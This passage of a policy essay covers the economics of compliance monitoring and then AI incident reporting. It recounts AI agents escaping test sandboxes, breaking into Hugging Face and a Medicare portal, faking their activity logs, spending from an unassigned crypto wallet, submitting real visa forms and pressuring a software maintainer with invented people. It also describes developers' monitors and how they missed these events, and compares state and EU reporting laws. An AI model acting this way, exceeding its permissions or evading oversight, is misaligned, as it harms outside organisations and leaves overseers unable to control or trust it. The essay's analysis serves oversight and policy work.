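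If the second effect is larger, monitoring increases the company's expected fines. The table shows an invented company with and without a monitoring program.

| | No program | Program, full fine | Program, reduced fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenses a year | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that authorities discover each | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine per discovered offense | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
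| Expected fines | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $720,000 |
| Cost of program | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total expected cost | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $920,000 |

The program prevents four offenses a year, but with the full fine it doubles the company's costs. Even a free program would leave the company worse off, because offenses fall by 40% while the chance of discovery triples. Expected fines rise and fall with the number of offenses multiplied by the chance of discovery, so a program is worthwhile for the company only if it lowers that product enough for the saving in fines to cover the program's cost.

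Bigger fines make this worse. If the fine doubled to $2 million, the company would lose $1.8 million a year by having the program instead of $1 million.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman (1997) compared several solutions to the problem. They favored regimes in which a company remains liable but pays a much lower penalty if it monitors its employees, reports what it finds and cooperates with the authorities. In the last column of the table, a fine of $400,000 makes the monitoring program slightly cheaper for the company than having no program. The authorities have to judge whether a program is genuine, since a company could set up a useless one to qualify for the lower penalty.

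Outside monitoring can also solve the problem. If a tool let the authorities discover 30% of offenses whether or not the company had a program, the company would expect $3 million in fines without one and $1.8 million with one, so spending $200,000 on prevention would save it money. Arlen's problem is therefore most serious where the company holds nearly all the evidence.

A company might fear lawsuits as well as fines, so it may have a reason to avoid looking for harms that no regulator could punish. Investigating a lawful harm creates a record that the company knew of the danger, and a victim could use the company's own warnings against it in a negligence suit.

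### Too many reports

Penalties for failing to report can also be too harsh. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) explains this problem using the reports that American banks file about customers who may be laundering money. A 2006 version of the paper contains most of the evidence.

Banks watch transactions and report suspicious ones, and investigators use the reports to decide where to look. A bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent, and a short report can't convey everything a clerk noticed. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

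Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank handles 1,000 slightly odd transfers. A hundred look very suspicious, and 40 of these are laundering. The other 900 look fairly ordinary, and nine of them are laundering. A report costs the bank $50, and investigators uncover 10% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

If the fine is $20,000, failing to report one of the very suspicious transfers costs the bank $800 on average, while failing to report an ordinary one costs $20. The bank therefore files 100 reports. Investigators with time for 100 cases look into all of them and can catch 40 launderers.

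If the fine rises to $100,000, not reporting an ordinary transfer costs the bank $100 on average, so it now reports all 1,000, ten times as many as before. Investigators can't tell which reports the bank took seriously. If they choose 100 at random, they will catch about five launderers, roughly an eighth as many as before.

A fine can also be too low, since a bank with little to fear won't monitor its customers. In Takáts's model, raising the fine from zero first increases prosecutions and then reduces them. If banks report everything, society is worse off than with no fines at all, because the reports are useless and banks still have to pay for them. The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators work harder on a more harmful crime and uncover more unreported cases, so a smaller fine is enough to make banks comply.

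The American figures fit this account. Fines and related payments for money-laundering offenses rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks increased their suspicious activity reports by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of money laundering stayed roughly constant. The agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were.

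This is suggestive, but a prosecution depends on much more than a bank's report, and prosecutors may have turned to other crimes for unrelated reasons. Estimates of a secret activity are also too rough to show that it stayed constant. Research from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and their quality fell in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

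The Italian result is compatible with Takáts's model, in which some pressure also improves reporting, because Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. The result shows that a rise in reports doesn't by itself prove that banks are filing needless ones. An agency also has to check what share of the reports turn out to be useful.

Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report. In the example, a $60 fee would raise the cost of a report to $110, and the bank would go back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious transfers, even with a fine of $100,000. Legislators might find the fee hard to justify, since the government would be charging banks for information about possible crimes.

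### Discounts for disclosure

Since 1995, EPA has offered something like the discount in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The company still has to pay back any significant amount it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

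*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly used the policy to disclose minor violations, such as missing paperwork. That may be partly because of the exclusion. A company also has more to lose in court by admitting a serious violation. *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures. The theory predicts this, since a discount is attractive only to someone who expects to be caught.

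### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation separates reporting from punishment. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes the details that identify people, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement.

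The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim write that it has revealed hazards the FAA could not have learned about elsewhere. They credit the legal protection and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. Commentators have proposed copying the system for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites aviation's limited immunity as an incentive to report, although the report names a different agency as the system's operator.

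The railroads copied it, with much less success. NASA also runs their system for confidential reports of close calls, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as the airlines to report voluntarily. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs rely on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Harms from general-purpose AI can occur in almost any line of business, so the people who see them may have no connection to the developer. Much of the aviation system's information comes from individuals protecting their own licenses, whereas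 a company deciding whether to report has to consider customers, investors and lawsuits.

### Learning and accountability

The railroad and aviation systems aim to learn what goes wrong so that people can prevent it. Other systems aim to hold someone accountable for a past harm. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both aims are rare in practice, because the aims call for opposite designs. People report more freely when nobody will punish them, but an agency can't hold anyone responsible with reports it has promised not to use. Wei and Heim conclude that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

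Their review covers nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Because it is a set of case studies, it can't measure how much information a combined system would lose. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. This gives some idea of how common the fear of courts obtaining them is, though physicians might act differently in practice.

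Some reporting duties have worked. When states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some regulators also get most of their information from mandatory reports. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database of drug and device problems come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them.

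But legislators usually limit mandatory reporting to serious harm, which is uncommon. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. An agency that receives only the serious cases will not learn of most near misses, and companies have little reason to report them voluntarily if a report can lead to a fine. Much the same is true of lawful harms below the reporting threshold, which a system designed for learning can use even though an accountability system would have nobody to punish for them.

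Wei and Heim note that a regulator sometimes has an incentive not to ask for incident reports, because a long list of incidents can suggest that it has failed. Agencies that don't regulate are better protected from this pressure. The review doesn't measure how often this happens, but the air monitors that stopped reporting on polluted days suggest that public bodies can avoid collecting information when bad results would count against them.

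Lawful harm could make that reluctance stronger. A regulator that asks for reports of violations can at least point to the fines that followed, but one that asks about harms it has no power to stop will collect a public record of problems with little action to show for it. Ben Uvaas, the Wisconsin official who feared thousands of satellite complaints about manure, had good reason to expect that many would concern farms his department couldn't act against.

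## Who monitors AI systems and what they have found

An AI system leaves most of its traces on its developer's computers, where outsiders can't look without permission, whereas anyone who buys the right satellite image can see manure on a snowy field. The lack of outside access matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, running commands and using websites. In 2026, agents being tested broke into other organizations' computers, submitted forms to government websites and downloaded data without permission. The developers found most of the known cases themselves, often months later.

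### What each monitor can see

Developers check their agents during and after tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has a language model review the full record of each internal agent session and rate the session's severity within 30 minutes, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*.

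These records include the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one OpenAI test, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Satellite images of a farm don't show the farmer's reasoning. But the developer owns the agent, the monitor and the records, so it decides who else sees the records.

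Developers also monitor their customers' agents and conversations. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, says that OpenAI reviews the agents' reasoning and actions in risky situations, such as transfers of sensitive data, and can stop a conversation. Like one of the Wisconsin tool's alerts before anyone had visited the field, a flag means only that somebody should look at what the agent did.

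*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a model to detect AI misbehavior from users' reactions, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Only the developer can search all users' conversations. Developers also flag some users who talk about violence, which raises separate questions about liability.

Outside evaluators who run tests on their own computers hold the results themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works this way, although it depends on developers for access to models with safety filters switched off. When a developer invites evaluators to investigate an incident, they see only the records the developer gives them.

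An organization that an agent attacks or contacts has its own server logs, which may show what happened but not whose agent did it. Similarly, ELPC's volunteers in Wisconsin could see manure without knowing whose it was.

Finally, public databases collect incidents that somebody has already reported, so they omit those that nobody has made public. The AI Incident Database has an entry on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face that draws on 12 reports, including press articles and company statements. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) labels the warning a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had occurred yet.

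### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the closed test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

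Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its AI-assisted monitoring with detecting it. The attack left more than 17,000 events in the company's logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had notified law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

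OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Staff investigated and on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. The companies needed both sets of records to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's test.

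OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, another alert led staff to a serious compromise of an internal software service. They took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the hacking tests two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet realize how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

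OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had full authority to stop its own test, so its choice in June resembles an agency's use of discretion. How bad that choice was depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

### Other incidents of 2026

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament.

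OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

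AISI had an incident of its own in July, when it gave seven models a hacking challenge with internet access and the developers' cyber filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

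AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody was monitoring the test itself as it ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Because AISI held the transcripts, it could keep studying them, and it published a further analysis on October 23.

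Anthropic disclosed two groups of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The second group in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) was less serious. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, identified one as the US State Department. A Claude model had submitted one visa application through the department's website in May and 19 more in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*,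 explains that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications.

Another Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and left the name and contact fields blank. Police had no obvious way to tell that the tip came from an AI model.

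OpenAI has also started a public list of cases in which its models misbehaved. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the reporting scheme on September 16 with six reports. By October 16 the list had 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader for that task marked some of the model's responses correct and did not consistently flag the behavior. In the latest case, on October 6, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found.

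### How long it took to tell anyone

The table measures each delay from the start of the incident. For Hugging Face, which already knew about the attack, the delay is how long OpenAI took to reveal the source.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before the affected party or an authority learned of it from those running the agent | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | 9 days | Intrusion into live systems; theft of private code |
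| Medicare portal, June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | 83 days | Access to non-public data; no sign of access to personal data |
| AISI's test, July 25–28 | AISI's security team, though a maintainer separately refused the code | AISI, itself an authority, knew after 3 days; it told GitHub, the site hosting the project, before publishing | None found |
| Earliest of Anthropic's four hacking-test cases, January | Anthropic, in August | More than 6 months | Unauthorized access to an outside system |
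| Visa forms, May and August | Anthropic, in late September | More than 4 months for the first; 5 to 10 weeks for the rest | No applications processed |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic, in late September | At least 2 months | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases, January to October | Mostly OpenAI | Often months | Varied, including unauthorized downloads and a payment |

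An incident can be reported late because nobody has noticed it or because somebody has noticed it but not yet reported it. In the Medicare case, at least 29 of the 83 days came after OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach, so the company could have told the Australians about a month earlier. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within about two weeks of discovering the false tip. Most of the delay in that case came before the discovery, and only better monitoring would have shortened that part.

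Some of the long delays reflect a backlog. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic searched old records and found incidents that their earlier monitoring had missed. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, which should help it find new incidents sooner. But the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, and those have the longest delays. If an agent broke into a website in June and nobody had noticed by December, the delay would already be more than five months.

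The concentration of OpenAI's cases in May and June is similarly hard to interpret. Its agents may have misbehaved more in those months, or the company may have searched those records more thoroughly.

### Why outsiders can't calculate a rate

In Wisconsin, the RegLab researchers could check farmers' explanations against earlier satellite images, sold by a company with no stake in whether a farm had broken the law. Environmental agencies rely heavily on readings from the companies and local governments they regulate, but researchers can sometimes check these readings against satellite data, as Zou did.

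Outsiders have no such second source for what happens inside a developer's test systems. Affected organizations' logs come closest, but they cover only incidents that reach those organizations, and someone has to recognize that an AI agent was involved. The developer usually runs the monitor and holds the complete record, and the public sees the cases the developer chooses to disclose.

The published cases may be a tiny fraction of the total. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Many were unsuccessful attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The published cases may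 therefore make the typical incident look more serious than it is.

A count of published incidents can also mislead people who compare developers. Suppose developers A and B each run a million agent tasks. A checks all of them, finds 20 incidents and publishes all 20. B checks a random tenth of its tasks, finds ten incidents and publishes five. If B's sample is typical, B had about 100 incidents, five times as many as A, even though it published only a quarter as many. To discover this, an outsider would need to know how many tasks each developer checked and how many incidents it left unpublished.

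Developers publish some rates of unwanted behavior by their models. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks that Anthropic had designed to be impossible to solve without escaping. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would try to escape in ordinary work.

Anthropic reported that its first search for past incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests and found three cases of unauthorized access. The search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

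Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to affect anyone outside, and dividing the four severe cases by that total would give a misleadingly low rate. The count also depends on what Anthropic considers severe. A month later it disclosed the visa forms and the police tip, which had not met that standard. Outsiders don't have the transcripts, so they can't test how a different definition would change the count.

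AISI could calculate a rate because it knew about every run in its test. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 21% of its 43 runs. Even these figures are hard to apply elsewhere, because some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

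Without a full count of confirmed detections, people outside the companies cannot calculate a violation share for AI incidents. They could count violations among the published cases, but the result would depend heavily on which cases the developers had published.

Journalists sometimes find cases that developers have not disclosed. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May before the company had publicly mentioned it, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A developer that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that does neither. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models had escaped their controls, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned against concluding much from the lack of announcements by Google DeepMind, Meta and others.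 Those developers may have disclosed less, and Meta has since disclosed incidents too.

### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face case, although California officials said state law did not require the company to report it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess its models' behavior. Their report, published in late August, found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. It also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so even a developer that shares all its records may be sharing some that its agents have altered.

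OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the warning signs in May and the days in July when OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The June 27 alert fell within the period, but the investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's staff had been right to let the test continue.

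OpenAI's technical report fills in part of this history, including the May warning signs and the June decision. It contains admissions that a company might have preferred to leave out, but the company under scrutiny wrote it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that METR and Redwood had done a good job but that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

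Outside review can help even before the reviewers start work. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, which revealed the January incident.

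## What AI incident-reporting laws require, and what they leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026. Three American states and the European Union require reporting by law, but only for events that meet a threshold, which under the state laws is usually a death or an injury. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have caused either.

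### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". The definition is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has four categories:

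- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" comes true.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

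The first three categories require actual harm. For the second, the harm presumably has to be enormous, because the laws define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If a model hacked a bank by itself and caused $900 million of damage but no injuries, the first three categories would not apply. They also would not apply if a foreign government stole the weights of a developer's best model, unless the theft led to an injury.

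Only the fourth category can include a near miss, and it is easy to overlook. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes California's rules on risk assessments but leaves out the state's incident reports. Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, which would rule out anything that goes wrong during a test. But the statute excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

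All three laws also require a faster report when a critical safety incident is likely to kill or seriously injure someone very soon. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this duty does not always cover a model that has escaped its developer's control and is about to hurt someone, though a sensible company would call the police anyway. The model has not yet caused an injury, so it does not meet the third category, and there is no critical safety incident to report unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

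### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face five days later.

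| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
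| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but these acts set no penalty for doing so. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties.

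OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, before either deadline would have passed, so the difference between 15 days and 72 hours would not have mattered. If the intrusion had been reportable, and the reporting period had begun when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials on July 20, the deadlines would have been August 4 under California's rule and July 23 under the other two.

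A reporting deadline could have mattered more for the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI had recorded that incident by August 12 but did not email the Australians until September 10. If the incident was reportable, a report would have been due by August 27 in California, or by August 15 under a 72-hour rule, counting from August 12. But the report would have gone to an American state office. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the victim, and California's lists only the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of reports from its emergency office. The deadlines also don't help while an incident remains undiscovered, as with the January case that Anthropic found in August.

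An incident report under California's SB 53 contains little more than the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law requires the state's emergency office to review these reports but does not authorize it to demand further records.

The public won't see the reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. California's legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will get only annual summaries with anonymized, combined figures.

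Members of the public can also file reports, through the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal run by Cal OES, California's emergency office. A company such as Hugging Face could therefore report an attack on its own systems. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review others.

Large developers must also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could alert officials to dangerous behavior that has not yet become an incident, but each developer decides what its assessments cover.

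### The Hugging Face intrusion under the state definition

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed the definition soon after OpenAI's announcement. They quickly ruled out the first three categories because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage. That left the fourth, which they divided into three elements.

**Did the models use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** They bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception now looks stronger, because in late August METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which developers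 use to monitor them. None of the three laws defines "deceptive techniques", so a lawyer could still argue that software has no intention to deceive.

**Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior?** Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met. The incident happened during an evaluation of whether models could carry out hacking tasks in a closed environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to see whether the models would escape and attack a real company.

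**Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy. Being able to hack without supervision makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities, and stealing test answers is far less harmful than killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. However, the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both, so one could reasonably argue that the element was met. Because the laws give no baseline for judging whether the risk has "materially increased", it is hard to say which argument would win.

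The intrusion was reportable only if it met all three elements. If a lawyer thought each had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance that the incident was reportable would be about 34%. A company's lawyers could therefore advise against reporting even if they thought each element was probably met.

California's emergency office was firmer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the legislation was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a fair description of the law, since an employee who falls for a phishing email has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it doesn't explain which reporting criterion the attack failed to meet, given that AI agents carried it out by themselves.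 METR and Redwood had also not yet published their findings about the faked logs when Snow spoke.

Arnold and Llerena object that this puts things in the wrong order. An official often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident indicates greater danger, without the information a report would provide. Under SB 53 the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the office may never learn of it. The office could assess the Hugging Face case only because the companies had already made it public.

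Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. No reports were known, which could mean that developers were ignoring the law or that no incident had met the reporting threshold.

### The EU's definition and its two reporting duties

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

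- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than the state one. Property damage has to be serious but can be far below $1 billion, and a death counts even if nobody lost control of the model or stole its weights.

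The fundamental-rights clause has no equivalent in the state laws. It could apply to a hiring tool that illegally rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, or to an agent that exposes personal data in breach of EU privacy law, even if nobody suffers physical or financial damage. But it applies only if some other law has been violated. If a hiring tool treats people unfairly in a way that no EU rule forbids, the clause doesn't cover the harm. Someone monitoring the tool would have to determine whether it broke a law before knowing whether the clause made the event reportable.

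The EU definition is narrower than the American one in one respect, because it requires that harm has already occurred. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer but was caught before causing harm.

The Act uses this definition in two reporting duties. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or damage to infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

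A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025, makes the second duty more specific. Developers that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and deaths within ten.

The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), delayed much of the high-risk regime. Most stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028 (ComplexDiscovery). The delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duty to report high-risk incidents is in another chapter, but it can have little effect until the rules that identify high-risk systems apply.

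The general-purpose duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A developer that ignores the duty can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the American states. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

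### Disagreement over the EU rules

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion (GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, September 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future intrusions may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that OpenAI had to report it.

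The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, which is one reason its coverage is in doubt. OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. A developer could argue that the exemption covers an incident involving only unreleased models, which are often its most capable. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and agents that break into another company's live systems are arguably operating in those conditions. That wording is hard to apply here because OpenAI did not plan the break-in.

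It can also be unclear whether an incident is severe enough that a company must report it. OpenAI did not file a formal report about a different incident, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv treats this as a failure to report but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before reporting is required. OpenAI may therefore have failed to report the RubyGems incident when it was required to, despite having reported another incident that it may not have had to report.

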